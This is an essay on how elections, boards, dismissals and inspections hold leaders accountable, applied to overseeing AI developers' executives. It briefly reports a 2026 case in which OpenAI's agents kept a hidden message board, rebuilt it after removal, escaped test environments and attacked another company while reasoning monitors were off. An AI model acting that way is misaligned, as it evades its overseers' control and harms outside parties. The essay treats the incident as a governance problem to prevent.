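However, comparing governors who can run again with those who can't can mislead. In a state with a two-term limit, the governors who can't run again have already won re-election and have four more years of experience. They may have less reason to work hard but be better at the job. Aruoba and colleagues compared the approval ratings of first-term and second-term governors in 32 states and found no clear difference. That could mean that elections don't affect performance, or that second-term governors' lower effort and greater ability cancel out.

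Alt and colleagues used changes in term limits to separate effort from competence. Between 1965 and 1992, 14 states that had allowed governors only one term in a row began to allow two. To measure effort, the researchers compared first-term governors who could run again with first-term governors who couldn't. Both groups had the same experience, but only the first had an election to win. To measure competence, they compared second-term governors who couldn't run again with first-term governors who couldn't. Neither group had an election to win, but voters had already reelected the second-term governors.

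| Compared with first-term governors who couldn't run again | First-term governors who could (effort) | Second-term governors who couldn't (competence) |
|---|---|---|
| State spending per person | About 5% lower | About 4% lower |
| State taxes per person | About 4% lower | About 3% lower |
| Interest rate on state debt | 0.06 percentage points lower | 0.07 percentage points lower |
| Economic growth | 0.7 percentage points higher | 0.5 percentage points higher, but possibly by chance |

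The two effects are about the same size. The extra growth under governors who could run again is about a quarter of these states' average growth rate, a large gain from the chance of a second term. The results also help explain why term limits seemed to matter less as the twentieth century went on. As states moved to two-term limits, more of the governors who couldn't run again had already won re-election, and their greater competence made up for their weaker incentive.

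Alt and colleagues count lower spending and taxes as better performance, partly because American voters tend to punish governors who raise them quickly. But a governor can also spend less by letting roads decay, so growth and borrowing costs are better evidence. The competence effect also doesn't prove that voters choose well, because re-elected governors have had four years to learn the job, and the study doesn't separate the effect of that experience from the effect of voters' selection.

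A study of Italian mayors suggests that experience matters a good deal. *Separating the Accountability and Competence Effects of Mayors on Municipal Spending* (Boetti, Galmarini and colleagues, 2023) examined 1,203 municipalities in Piedmont between 1998 and 2006. Mayors could serve only two terms, but their deputies could then run for the job. Experienced mayors, including new ones who had been deputies, spent about 13% less on capital projects than newcomers did. Mayors in their last term spent about as much whether or not their deputy was running to succeed them, so electoral incentives made no detectable difference.

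This is weaker evidence against the threat of removal than it seems. Wanting a deputy to win motivates a leader less than wanting to keep their own job, and lower capital spending could mean efficiency or neglect. But if experience explains much of the competence effect, overseers who dismiss a leader lose the kind of experience that helped make second-term governors better.

Aruoba and colleagues estimated what American governors would have done under different rules. They estimate that 52% of governors work hard whatever the rules. The chance of a second term persuades 27% of the others to work hard in their first, which raises the share of hard-working first-term governors by 13 percentage points. A two-term system improves voters' welfare by 4.2% over a one-term system. About two-thirds of the gain comes from extra effort and the rest from better selection.

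These estimates depend on the researchers' model and on their use of approval ratings to measure performance. If voters blame a governor for a recession that began elsewhere, the ratings will include that mistake. If the estimates are accurate, the effect is real but limited, since almost three-quarters of the governors who needed an incentive did not respond to this one.

### How countries fare after incumbents lose

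The governor studies mostly concern the threat of removal. *Electoral Turnovers* (Marx, Pons and Rollet, 2025) examines what happens when voters do remove a president or governing party, using 2,488 national elections between 1946 and 2018. It compares countries where the president or governing party narrowly lost with countries where they narrowly won, much as Artiles and colleagues did with Peruvian recalls.

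Countries did better in the four years after an election if the incumbent had lost. An index of growth, inflation, unemployment and trade improved by 0.27 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely results usually vary). A broader index that included human development and the quality of democracy improved by 0.28. Trade and inflation improved most, while the effect on growth in income per person was smaller.

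The results largely held in elections when global oil prices had moved against the incumbent's country, where the leader may just have been unlucky. This suggests that the benefit does not arise only because incumbents who nearly lose are worse than most and almost anyone would improve on them. Other tests suggested that the benefit was not confined to close elections. Marx and colleagues think that new leaders have more to prove and that governments deteriorate after many years in power. They also found that perceived corruption fell after a change.

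This should reassure anyone who fears that removing a leader usually does more harm than good. It doesn't show that voters judged well, because in a close election about half of them voted to keep the incumbent. If anything, it suggests that voters keep too many leaders.

The result may not carry over to smaller organisations. Marx and colleagues found no damage to national administrations, but they cite studies of local government in which a change of party led to upheaval among public employees and worse performance. An AI developer could be more like a local government, since most of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave when the board dismissed Altman.

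### School boards and test scores

Elections can improve performance in these ways only if voters respond to it, and there is some sign that they do. Alt and colleagues found that, in American states where governors could serve at least two terms, economic growth was about 0.7 percentage points lower under first-term governors who lost or withdrew than under those who won re-election.

School board elections are a more direct test than elections for governor, because a school board has one main job while a governor is responsible for dozens of policies. Test scores give voters a rough measure of how well the board is doing. Most board elections are nonpartisan, so voters can't simply choose their usual party.

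Berry and Howell (2007), in *Accountability and Local Elections*, studied 499 school-board races in South Carolina, which had introduced a new statewide test in 1999. In the 2000 elections, board members' vote share was roughly three percentage points higher in neighbourhoods where scores had risen by about 4 percentile points than in those where scores had fallen by 4. The average member in a contested race won 58% of the vote, so a swing of this size could remove up to two-fifths of the winning margin.

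Falling scores also seem to have discouraged members from standing again. Where district scores had risen strongly, 84% of members were likely to seek re-election, compared with 71% where scores had fallen. Voters may therefore have had more influence than the results show, because some members left before anyone could vote against them.

The pattern disappeared in 2002 and 2004, when changes in test scores had no detectable effect on votes or on members' decisions to run. Berry and Howell think this was because newspapers covered the new tests heavily in 2000 and then lost interest, while interest groups and people in public education tried to discredit the tests. That is plausible, but three elections are too few to confirm it. The effect on votes in 2000 also passed only a loose test of statistical significance, so it could partly be chance.

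Who votes may also matter. Payson's *When Are Local Incumbents Held Accountable for Government Performance?* (2017) found that test scores affected board members' re-election less when no presidential election was held on the same day. Turnout was about 32% in presidential years, 25% in midterm years and under 15% in other years. When few ordinary voters take part, organised groups have more influence. Brookings' *Test scores and school boards* notes that the priorities of California's teachers' union include less testing and higher salaries, so the union's supporters may not judge a board by test scores.

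Later studies disagree about how much voters care. De Benedictis-Kessner (2025), in *Why We Can't Have Nice Things (in American Cities)*, describes one study that found test scores had little effect on board members' re-election, and another that found voters responded to white pupils' scores but not to Black pupils'. His own data, from 519 contests in different parts of the country, suggest that board members gain about 0.9 points of the vote when the share of pupils reaching the expected standard rises by one percentage point. The estimate is uncertain, but it is roughly in line with Berry and Howell's result for 2000.

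### The economy and the wrong politicians

Most research on retrospective voting concerns the economy. *Accountability for the Local Economy at All Levels of Government* (De Benedictis-Kessner and Warshaw, 2020) compares economic conditions in American counties with election results from 1969 to 2018. Where the local economy did well, the president's party gained votes at nearly every level of government. Sitting governors and members of the House of Representatives benefited too.

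Voters respond to results, but they often reward people who had little to do with those results. A candidate for state office can gain votes because a factory opened nearby and the president belongs to the same party, which gives the candidate no reason to work harder.

Studies of recent American elections also disagree about which results voters care about. *Do Voters Punish Inflation or Pay Cuts?*, by Riaño and Trebbi, compares counties between 2021 and 2024, when a Democrat was president. Republicans gained where real wages had fallen, and inflation itself predicted their gains less well. PsyPost's *Donald Trump gained 2024 votes in areas where inflation was worse* describes a study that seems to conflict with this. The two could be compatible, because rising prices reduce the value of wages unless pay keeps up. The difference matters to a president choosing between lower inflation and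 higher pay.

Some voters hardly respond to performance. Schaffner and Soler found that people who identified with a party generally stuck with its nominee unless their own finances were in the most serious trouble. Economic insecurity led many independents to vote against the party in power. In a divided electorate, a minority of voters may provide most of politicians' incentive to perform well.

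City elections can reward the wrong mayors. De Benedictis-Kessner describes Jim Suttle, who became mayor of Omaha in 2009 and inherited an $11 million budget gap. By 2013 he had repaired the city's finances, and wages were rising, crime was down and school test scores had improved. But he lost re-election by 57% to 42%. In Memphis, Jim Strickland won a second term in 2019 with 62% of the vote, although the city had the second-highest crime rate of any large American city and its wages were growing more slowly than the state's.

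Two cases prove little, and the voters may have had other good reasons. But in *The Fog of Accountability*, the finished version of the same book, de Benedictis-Kessner concludes that local elections routinely fail to punish bad politicians or reward good ones. He blames confusing institutions, poor news coverage and a lack of serious competition. Sitting politicians often scare off good challengers, so voters have nobody better to choose.

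### Giving voters the facts

If voters make mistakes because they know too little, telling them more should help. The Metaketa initiative, a programme of coordinated experiments, tested this on an unusually large scale. *Information, Accountability, and Cumulative Learning* (Dunning and colleagues, 2019) reports on the seven trials planned in six countries. Researchers completed six of them, in Benin, Brazil, Burkina Faso, Mexico and Uganda. Shortly before an election, the teams gave randomly chosen voters information about their politicians or candidates. In Burkina Faso, for example, they told voters about the quality of municipal services.

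On average, the information had no detectable effect on how people voted, whether the news was good or bad. The teams had agreed in advance how to combine their results, so they couldn't pick the most favourable comparisons afterwards. The result is strong evidence that a leaflet or a short video just before an election usually changes little. It is weaker evidence about the effect of information that voters receive over several years from sources they already trust.

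Brazil's audits of its mayors had a much larger effect. From 2003 the federal government chose municipalities by lottery, audited how they had spent federal money and published the findings. In *Exposing Corrupt Politicians*, Ferraz and Finan (2008) compared mayors whose audits came out before the 2004 election with similar mayors whose audits came out afterwards. Where auditors had found two corrupt violations, publication before the election reduced the mayor's chance of re-election by about 7 percentage points, or about 11 points in places with a local radio station. A clean audit improved a mayor's chances where local radio could spread the news.

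Several of the Metaketa trials also concerned misuse of public money, so the evidence does not establish that voters punish corruption but ignore ordinary failure. In the Brazilian trial, researchers told voters whether official auditors had approved or rejected their mayor's accounts, and this made no clear difference to their votes. How the news reached people may therefore matter as much as what it was about. The audits that Ferraz and Finan studied were public, so radio stations and rival candidates could discuss them for weeks, while a leaflet reaches one household at a time.

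Even so, the corruption evidence doesn't straightforwardly support a performance ground, because when an audit finds fake receipts, voters learn that someone did wrong.

### Sharks, droughts and blind blame

Some researchers think that voters do not really judge performance. In *Democracy for Realists*, Achen and Bartels (2016) argue that people punish whoever is in office when life gets worse, even if no government could have prevented it. Their best-known example is from New Jersey, where sharks killed four people in July 1916. They estimate that the attacks reduced President Woodrow Wilson's share of the vote in the state's beach counties by about three percentage points when he ran for re-election that November.

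Fowler and Hall (2018) checked this in *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?*, using every recorded fatal shark attack in American history and county results for presidential elections from 1872 to 2012. They found little sign that attacks hurt the president's party. The effect in New Jersey shrank when they made the comparison in other reasonable ways, and similar results often appeared in places and years without an attack.

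Fowler and Hall have the stronger argument, because an effect that appears in one state in one year could easily be a coincidence. But Achen and Bartels don't rely only on sharks. They also estimate that in 2000, 2.8 million people voted against Al Gore, the candidate of the president's party, because their states had been too dry or too wet. This example is harder to interpret, because voters might have had fair complaints about how the government responded to droughts and floods. The county evidence on the economy is more worrying than either, since it covers half a century and shows politicians gaining or losing votes over conditions that most of them could barely influence.

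### Why prevention goes unrewarded

Voters who assign blame correctly may still reward the wrong kind of work. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared federal spending on natural disasters in American counties with votes in presidential elections. The president's party gained votes for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparation, such as reinforcing buildings or moving people away from places that flood.

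Healy and Malhotra estimate that a dollar spent on preparation prevents about $15 of later damage. A president who cares only about votes would still neglect preparation, because it costs money now and much of the benefit arrives after the next election. If it works, it also leaves less damage to repair and fewer chances to win votes by sending relief.

This is probably the most important finding here for AI developers, because much of their safety work is prevention. If OpenAI's leaders had kept their agents contained in the summer of 2026, they would have received little credit, but a quick and honest response to the attack could win them praise. Overseers who judged only what they could see might think better of leaders who handled an accident well than of leaders who prevented one.

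The voters in this study had little reason to read a county's preparedness budget. A board can ask for the equivalent, and it can dismiss a chief executive for neglecting precautions even if nothing has gone wrong yet. For example, it could have outside evaluators try to get an agent out of its test environment, then judge the leaders by how often the evaluators succeeded and how quickly staff fixed the weaknesses. The board could then see the results of some preventive work. School tests did something similar for voters, most of whom have no children in school and can't observe how well pupils are learning.

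However, such a measure works only while people use it to judge leaders. South Carolina kept publishing test scores after 2000, but they stopped affecting votes. If directors stop reading the evaluators' reports, or the company persuades them that the tests are unfair, the leaders' incentive to prevent accidents will weaken even though the tests continue.

### When judging by results works

Voters judge performance better when they know who is responsible. De Benedictis-Kessner compared cities with one law-enforcement agency with cities where several agencies made arrests. One extra crime per 100 residents lowered a mayor's vote share by about 2.9 percentage points in cities with a single agency, but had no detectable effect in cities with several. Memphis had seven such agencies in 2019, including university police forces, which may have helped Strickland.

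The evidence on schools shows a similar pattern to the evidence on crime. In school districts that covered only one city, board members gained about 2.2 points of the vote for each one-point rise in the share of pupils reaching the expected standard. They gained nothing in districts that covered several cities. The single-city estimate rests on just 65 contests, so its size is doubtful.

In another of his experiments, de Benedictis-Kessner told people which government was responsible for public transport. Their opinion of that government was then more likely to reflect the quality of the service. This may help explain the disappointing Metaketa trials, because news of a bad result is of little use to voters who don't know whom to blame. But the experiment measured approval, and people may change their opinion of a government without changing their vote.

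Responsibility is hard to trace at OpenAI because many of the same people sit on both boards and a separate committee oversees safety. Naming decision-makers, as Rosenbacke and colleagues propose, would help.

Results also have to be visible. De Benedictis-Kessner found that in Oakland's 2018 election, the mayor did better in neighbourhoods where the roads had improved. Drivers and cyclists can see potholes, just as Peruvian voters could see uncollected rubbish. Crime and wages across a whole city are harder to see, and they affected city elections only where local news outlets covered local politics more.

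Politicians take advantage of this. De Benedictis-Kessner, in *Strategic Government Communication About Performance*, analysed more than 110,000 press releases from American cities and found that local politicians communicated more about crime and the economy when these were improving. An overseer who relies on a company's announcements should expect them to favour good news in the same way. This is a good reason to require incident reports on a fixed form, so that a developer has to report bad months as well as good ones.

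The third condition is a fair comparison. In South Carolina, voters in 2000 responded to changes in scores rather than their level. That was sensible, because a board member who takes over weak schools can improve them considerably and still have below-average scores. But Brookings doubts that school boards can affect academic results more than modestly, so voters who remove a board when scores fall may be punishing people who could have done little about it.

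A fair comparison of AI developers would have to account for how many agents each one runs and how thoroughly it searches for incidents. A company that searches its old test transcripts, as Anthropic did, will find more incidents than one that doesn't, so overseers who compare only the totals will penalize the more thorough company.

Better information achieves little if the decision depends on something else. Aruoba and colleagues estimate that if voters could see exactly how hard each governor worked, the share of governors responding to the incentive, among those who needed one, would rise from 27% to 42%. Voters' welfare would rise by only 0.5%, partly because elections also depend on matters unrelated to performance. If effort were visible and those other influences disappeared, every governor would work hard in the first term, and welfare would rise by 4.8%. A board that receives excellent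 safety reports but keeps its chief executive because the share price is high is in much the same position as voters who can see a governor's effort but are still influenced by other matters.

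## Telling poor performance from bad luck

Even a board that ignores the share price has to decide how much of a bad result was its chief executive's fault. Serious incidents depend partly on chance, so a careful developer can have three in a few months and a careless one none in a year. Voters, company boards and football clubs all often misjudge luck, even though boards and clubs have more information and more at stake than voters.

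### How often a careful developer fails the test

Suppose a careful developer averages two serious incidents a year and a careless one averages four. These figures are invented for illustration. Suppose also that incidents happen independently and at a steady rate. The number in any period then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counting random events. If the average for the period is m, the chance of exactly k incidents is

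e^(−m) × m^k / k!

Suppose overseers remove the leader of any developer that has three or more incidents in six months. A careful developer that averages one incident in that time has an 8% chance of having three or more, while a careless developer that averages two has a 32% chance. A single test therefore misses the careless developer about two-thirds of the time. Repeating the test catches more careless leaders but also gives careful ones more chances to be unlucky.

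| Rule | Careful leader removed | Careless leader removed | Share of removed leaders who were careful, if one developer in five is careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three or more incidents in six months, tested once | 8% | 32% | 50% |
| The same test, run four times over two years | 28% | 79% | 59% |
| Seven or more incidents in two years, tested once | 11% | 69% | 39% |

The last column is high because most developers in the example are careful, so even a low error rate among them produces many wrongful removals. The two-year test does better because luck affects the results less over a longer period, but it leaves a careless leader in charge for two years. Real incident counts would probably be less reliable than these, because one flaw can cause several incidents.

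Counting catastrophes is almost useless for telling a safer developer from a riskier one. Suppose a developer has either a 1% or a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and an overseer thinks the two equally likely. The chance of five clean years, meaning years without a catastrophe, is 95.1% for the safer kind and 90.4% for the riskier kind. Five clean years shift the odds by a factor of only 1.05, so the overseer should be 51% sure that the developer is the safer kind. Doubling the odds would take about 68 clean years. A single catastrophe would double the odds that the developer is the riskier kind, but the overseer wants to act before one happens.

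The incident count also depends on what a company chooses to report. If the careless developer reports only a quarter of its incidents, its chance of failing the six-month test falls from 32% to about 1%, while the careful developer, which reports everything, still fails 8% of the time. The rule would then remove an honest and careful leader more than five times as often as a careless and secretive one.

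### Chief executives and their industry's slumps

In theory, a board judging its chief executive should ignore whatever the executive could not control. If every oil company loses money because the oil price falls, the loss is little evidence of how well any one of them is run. Jenter and Kanaan (2015), in *CEO Turnover and Relative Performance Evaluation*, tested whether boards do this, using 875 forced departures at 3,042 firms between 1993 and 2009. They separated the part of each firm's performance that moved with its industry from the part that didn't. When the industry part fell from the best tenth to the worst tenth, the chance of a dismissal doubled.

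Boards made some allowance for bad conditions, but too little. A slump greatly increased the risk of dismissal for chief executives who were doing worse than their peers, but hardly changed it for those who were doing better.

This pattern may reflect sound judgment rather than boards mistaking bad luck for bad management. A slump may expose weaknesses that easy conditions hide, or it may call for different skills, such as cutting costs instead of expanding. *CEO Turnover in a Competitive Assignment Framework* (2010) shows that it can be efficient for dismissals to depend on the whole industry's results.

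The finding is also disputed. Fee, Hadlock and colleagues (2015), in *Robust Models of CEO Turnover*, concluded that the industry effect was not robust. Jenter and Kanaan (2014), in an *Internet Appendix* to their paper, had obtained similar results when they allowed each industry, or each firm, to respond differently to its peers' performance. The size of the effect remains uncertain.

Firms rarely admit to dismissing a chief executive, so official dismissals are a poor guide to how many leave because of bad results. Jenter and Lewellen (2020), in *Performance-induced CEO turnover*, avoid the problem by ignoring the stated reasons. They assume that departures from the best-performing firms have nothing to do with performance, and attribute any higher rate elsewhere to worse results. For example, suppose 10% of chief executives leave the best firms each year and 19% leave a weaker group.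 The chance of a departure caused by performance in the weaker group is then

(0.19 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10) = 10%

Jenter and Lewellen estimate that poor performance causes between 38% and 55% of all chief executive departures, after allowing for those who would have left anyway. That is about twice the share that earlier studies classified as forced. Supposedly voluntary departures ran at 6.8% a year among the top 5% of performers and 13.7% among the bottom 5%. It is therefore ordinary in business for chief executives to lose their jobs over poor results, without proof of wrongdoing.

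Only the most recent three to four years of results affected chief executives' departures, and boards reacted about as strongly to new results in the tenth year as in the early years. If a chief executive's ability never changed, a board should give old and new results equal weight, and each new result should change its opinion less as the record grows. Jenter and Lewellen suggest that a leader's fit with the company may change over time, in which case recent results deserve more weight. Giving recent results more weight would suit AI developers, whose work changes quickly, but luck has a larger effect on a shorter record.

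It is less clear whether these dismissals help. Van Ours (2026), in *Dust in the Wind*, cites a review of 91 studies, published between 1960 and 2010, of top executives' dismissals. The review found no effect on performance distinguishable from zero. However, *Product Market Competition Shocks, Firm Performance, and CEO Turnover* reports that after large tariff cuts increased competition, firms that forced out their chief executives improved compared with similar firms that made no change. Dismissal may work better when a company's circumstances have changed and it needs a different kind of leader.

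### Football clubs that sack their coaches

Football offers better data than business because clubs play almost every week and bookmakers publish odds before each match. Researchers can compare a team's results with what informed people expected given the strength of its opponents.

Van Ours and van Tuijl (2016) studied 14 seasons of the top Dutch football league in *In-season head-coach dismissals and the performance of professional football teams*. Teams did better after replacing their coach mid-season, but results also improved in comparable cases where the club kept its coach. The researchers therefore concluded that the change had not helped.

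In his 2026 paper, van Ours repeated the analysis for seven more recent seasons, in which 31 of 126 coaches lost their jobs before the season ended. He compared these cases with seasons in which the same club had been about equally disappointing but kept its coach. Clubs improved by 0.21 points per match after changing coach, compared with 0.38 in the seasons without a change (a win is worth three points). The difference could easily be due to chance, and with so few cases a modest benefit or harm could go unnoticed.

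Sports clubs usually replace a manager when results are at their worst, which is usually when poor play and bad luck coincide. The bad luck tends not to last, so results improve whoever is in charge. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. An AI developer that replaced its chief executive after an unusually bad half-year would probably see fewer incidents in the next one, and the board might wrongly credit the new leader.

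A larger study suggests that clubs give too much weight to results that partly reflect luck. In *For What It's Worth*, Van Ours (2025) examined 264 coach replacements in Europe's five biggest football leagues. He judged the quality of play by "expected goals", which add up the chance that each shot would go in, given where and how the player took it. Of the 264 coaches, 223 lost their jobs after a run of three matches in which their teams won no more points than their play deserved. Recent results affected the risk of dismissal in all five leagues, but recent quality of play had a clear separate effect only in Germany.

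*Outcome Bias Under Pressure* (Jedelhauser, Flepp and colleagues, 2024) measured luck by injuries to the opposing teams' most important players, which a coach can hardly influence. The study covered 149 dismissals in the same five leagues. A coach had about a 1% chance of being dismissed after any given match. This chance was 0.28 percentage points lower, a drop of more than a quarter, for a team with one standard deviation more luck over the season. Bad luck accounted for most of the effect, and it harmed coaches more when the team was lower in the league than the year before.

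The last result is worrying for AI, because a board is most likely to consider dismissing its chief executive just after a serious incident, when the pressure is greatest. More information may not be enough to protect her from being blamed for bad luck. Jedelhauser and colleagues cite an experiment in which people punished others for bad luck even though they could see exactly how much of the outcome was due to effort and how much to luck.

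Dismissal can still help when the performance really was poor. Flepp and Franck (2021), in *The Performance Effects of Wise and Unwise Managerial Dismissals*, used expected goals to separate teams that had played badly from teams that had been unlucky. Sacking the coach of a team that had played badly improved results compared with similar teams that kept theirs. However, *Coaches on Fire or Firing the Coach?* (2019), which used a different method on ten seasons of Italian football, found that dismissal brought a very small gain in the short term and a significant loss in the long term.

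None of these comparisons measures the effect of the threat of being fired. Coaches who kept their jobs also knew they could lose them, which may have made all the coaches work harder. The studies show only that firing a coach often does little for the club that does it.

Van Ours also gives a reason a club might sensibly replace a coach who is better than the average newcomer. In his model, coaches' ability is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a club facing relegation earns nothing unless its coach's ability is at least, say, 0.6. A coach rated 0.55 is certain to fail, while a newcomer, who averages only 0.5, has a 40% chance of success. The gamble makes sense because a worse coach can't leave the club worse off. An AI developer's leader can always make things worse, so its overseers have less reason to gamble on an unknown replacement.

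### Comparing developers with one another

Comparing a company with its peers is the standard way to account for luck that affects them all. If someone publishes a new way to get past AI models' safeguards, incidents may rise at every developer, so a board should ask whether they rose more at its own company than at the others. Boards can learn to do this. *Changing of the Guards* finds that firms with a succession plan rely mainly on information specific to the firm when they dismiss a chief executive. The plan may not be the cause, since well-run boards may both plan for succession and judge performance this way, but preparing a plan takes little effort.

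However, a comparison with peers can't remove luck that affects only one company. All the luck in the worked example is of this kind, so subtracting the other developers' average would leave the careful developer's bad luck in place and add some of its rivals' luck.

Peers are also a poor standard in an industry with only a few large companies, because each one influences the others. Jenter and Kanaan point out that it may be right to hold chief executives there partly responsible for their peers' results. Suppose one AI developer rushes out a model and its rivals cut their testing to keep up. Incidents then rise across the industry, and the first company looks no worse than average. Comparison with peers would also protect every developer's leaders if all the developers were careless.

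### Counting near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't, such as an agent that escapes its test environment but is caught before it reaches anyone else's systems. Near misses outnumber disasters, much as shots outnumber goals, so luck affects their total less. Van Ours cites research showing that a team's recent expected goals predict its future results better than its recent goals do.

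Counting near misses could make it much easier to tell poor performance from bad luck. Suppose both developers in the worked example have ten near misses for every serious incident, so the careful one averages 20 near misses a year and the careless one 40. A rule that removed leaders after 15 or more near misses in six months would remove the careful developer's leaders 8% of the time, as before, and the careless developer's 90% of the time, up from 32%.

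Judging a developer by its near misses works only if near misses and disasters have the same causes. A developer could be good at containing agents and bad at protecting its model weights from thieves, and a count of escapes would not reveal the second problem. There is also no long record of AI disasters to check whether escapes predict them. Similarly, Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that frequent halts to a company's own work can mean that staff are vigilant, or that controls are so weak that staff have to keep stepping in.

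Near misses are also easier to hide than serious incidents because there is no victim to report them. Hugging Face announced its own breach, but nobody outside OpenAI could have announced the message board that its staff found in June. If every near miss that a company reports counts against its chief executive, she has a strong reason to stop people looking for them. To avoid this, overseers could use the company's own reports only to learn from, and judge her on the near misses that outside evaluators find and on what she does after a warning.

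A repeated failure is especially good evidence of poor performance. OpenAI's agents lost their message board when the company rebuilt the service that hosted it. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, the agents set up a replacement only days after testing resumed. The first message board might have been bad luck, since few people would have thought to look for one, but the second is much harder to excuse.

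### Judging the decision

Overseers can judge a decision by what people knew when they made it, as Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend, instead of trying to measure luck. Under their proposal, reviewers examining a serious bad outcome would rely on a record, written before the decision, of who supplied the evidence, who challenged it, who decided, and whether anyone could still reverse the decision. The record would also cover earlier choices, such as which incidents the company had classed as minor.

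In the worked example, the careful developer and the careless one can both have three incidents in six months. Reviewers could tell them apart by asking what each developer's leader did after the first two incidents.

Reviewers who know the outcome of a decision may judge it unfairly. In an experiment by Baron and Hershey, which Jedelhauser and colleagues describe, students rated decisions about medical procedures more highly when the procedure had succeeded, even though they knew the odds. Someone who knows that OpenAI's agents went on to attack another company will probably find the alert of 27 June more alarming than it looked at the time. For less famous incidents, a board could give some reviewers the record without the outcome.

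A standard based on what leaders knew can also reward ignorance. When OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board, so a strict reading of the standard would excuse them. It is better to ask what they would have known if they had made reasonable enquiries. In this case, asking their own responders would have been enough.

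### Whether leaders can hide behind paperwork

One objection to a process standard is that it protects any leader whose paperwork is in order. A chief executive could commission a risk assessment, record an objection, write a short reply and go ahead as planned. Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge this danger. They cite research on organisations that adopt respectable procedures and then carry on as before, and they warn that a company may log a challenge only after it has made the decision.

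The paper's main safeguard is to publish how many decisions changed after someone objected, and to test under independent observation whether the company can stop its systems. The second check is stronger, because a company could inflate the number of changed decisions by proposing things it never meant to do and then dropping them. The paper offers arguments rather than evidence, and it acknowledges that the theories behind its proposals don't show that they will work.

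Results can reveal poor risk management behind good paperwork if leaders have to make predictions. Before each risky test, a chief executive could write down the chance of an escape. Suppose she puts it at 2% for each of 50 tests. If she is right, and the tests are independent, the chance of four or more escapes is less than 2%. A board that sees four has good reason to think she underestimated the risk, however thorough her files are. She could protect herself by writing 20% every time, but then she would have to explain why she allowed such dangerous tests. Someone independent would have to count the escapes. This method can't help with catastrophes, which are too rare to check a forecast against.

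Paperwork protects leaders most when the burden is on overseers to find the flaw in it. American banking law instead makes some executives of failing banks show why they should stay, and an AI developer's board could require the same of its leaders after a serious incident. OpenAI's leaders would then have had to produce documents, written before the attack, that gave their reasons for continuing the test on 27 June and restarting on 7 July. If they had no such documents, or if the documents ignored what responders had already found, the board could have dismissed them without deciding how much of the attack was bad luck.

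## How often to review and how soon to remove

Even a board that judges its leaders fairly has to decide when to review them. Frequent reviews catch trouble sooner, but they also push leaders towards work that will look good by the next review. Decisions about a dangerous test should also be made much faster than a decision about whether to replace a chief executive.

### Fixed dates or surprise inspections

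*Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) models a regulator that inspects a firm whose quality is either high or low. Quality changes partly by chance and partly through effort that outsiders can't see. The firm knows its current quality, but the regulator has to pay for an inspection to learn it, and then makes the result public. Between inspections the public can only guess, and the firm earns more when the guess is favourable. For an AI developer, quality could be the state of its safeguards.

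Effort pays only if its effect is still there at the next inspection. A distant inspection motivates the firm less, because the firm values later income less (at a rate r) and because quality may change again before anyone looks (at a rate λ). Let k be the cost of effort and T the time until the next inspection. The firm makes a full effort only if, at every moment,

E[e^(−(r+λ)T)] ≥ k(r+λ)/λ

where E means the average over the possible inspection dates.

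With fixed dates, this condition is hardest to meet just after an inspection, when the next one is furthest away. The regulator has to make the gap short enough to motivate the firm on that day, so the firm has more incentive than it needs for the rest of the period. If an inspection is equally likely on any day, the incentive is constant, and the regulator can set it no higher than necessary. Varas and colleagues use r = 0.1, λ = 1 and k = 0.2 in an example. If the unit of time is a year, their formulas require a fixed inspection at least every 16.5 months, but a random one only every 3.2 years on average. The regulator can therefore get the same effort from the firm with fewer than half as many inspections if their timing is random.

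Inspecting on random dates wastes effort if the overseer mainly wants information, perhaps to decide whether hospitals should rely on a model. An inspection a week after the last one will almost certainly find the same thing, so it is better to wait until the old result is too out of date to trust. The US aviation regulator, for example, requires some aircraft checks after a set number of flight hours. American restaurants, by contrast, get surprise hygiene inspections because they could clean up just for a scheduled visit.

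When the overseer wants both effort and information, the best policy can be a mixture of fixed and random inspection dates. After each inspection, the firm has a quiet period without inspections. It may then be inspected on the day the period ends or at any time after that. In the example, a regulator that allowed six quiet months would have to inspect 21% of firms on the day the period ended, or 57% if it allowed a year. Fixed dates alone work best when inspections are cheap and effort costs the firm little.

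Combining a scheduled review of the whole safety framework with unannounced checks on monitoring and containment usually seems right for an AI overseer. A surprise check at OpenAI in June 2026 could have found that the monitors that read models' reasoning were not running on the cybersecurity tests. With advance notice of the date, a company could have switched them on just for that week.

A regulator that oversees hundreds of firms can show that it picks them at random, but this is harder when only a handful of companies build the most capable models. After the dispute over Fable, a developer might suspect that its "random" inspection was a punishment, so someone independent should probably draw the dates by lot.

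The other complication is that the main model leaves out fines, outside news and firms that report their own problems. Varas and colleagues expect limited fines to favour fixed dates. Wagner and Knoepfle (2021) find in *Relational enforcement* that fixed inspections can achieve the highest possible compliance when a firm discloses its own breaches and inspections are suspended while it admits to one. That would suit a developer that always knows when its safeguards have failed, but OpenAI's leaders did not know in June what their own responders had found, so they could not disclose it.

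### Work that pays off after the review

Shorter gaps between reviews create a different problem, because some of the most useful work takes a long time to show results. Bonfiglioli and Gancia, in *Uncertainty, Electoral Incentives and Political Myopia*, describe a politician who can invest in the future or use the same resources to improve results now. Voters see only the current results and judge the politician's ability by them, so the politician invests too little in order to look capable.

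Voters in this model expect the politician to do this and allow for it, so they aren't fooled. But a politician who invested more than voters expected would look less able than he was and might lose his job, so he underinvests even though nobody gains from it.

More accurate measurement can give politicians more reason to neglect the future. When results are noisy, neglecting the future does less to help them get re-elected. Bonfiglioli and Gancia find some support for this in 20 rich countries between 1975 and 2000, where governments controlled their deficits more tightly after volatile periods. That is only a correlation, and noise also weakens the incentive to work hard, so it would be foolish to make results noisier on purpose.

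The finding complicates the case for counting near misses. A more accurate count gives a chief executive a stronger reason to improve this quarter's figure and put off rebuilding the test environment, which might take a year. Bonfiglioli and Gancia find that letting voters see a politician's choices, even imperfectly, sometimes reduces the problem. A board could do the same by asking evaluators inside the company whether the rebuilding is on schedule. They also consider limiting politicians to one term, which removes the temptation but also the benefits of re-election. Such a limit can be worthwhile only when holding office is very rewarding and long-term policies matter more than effort and selection.

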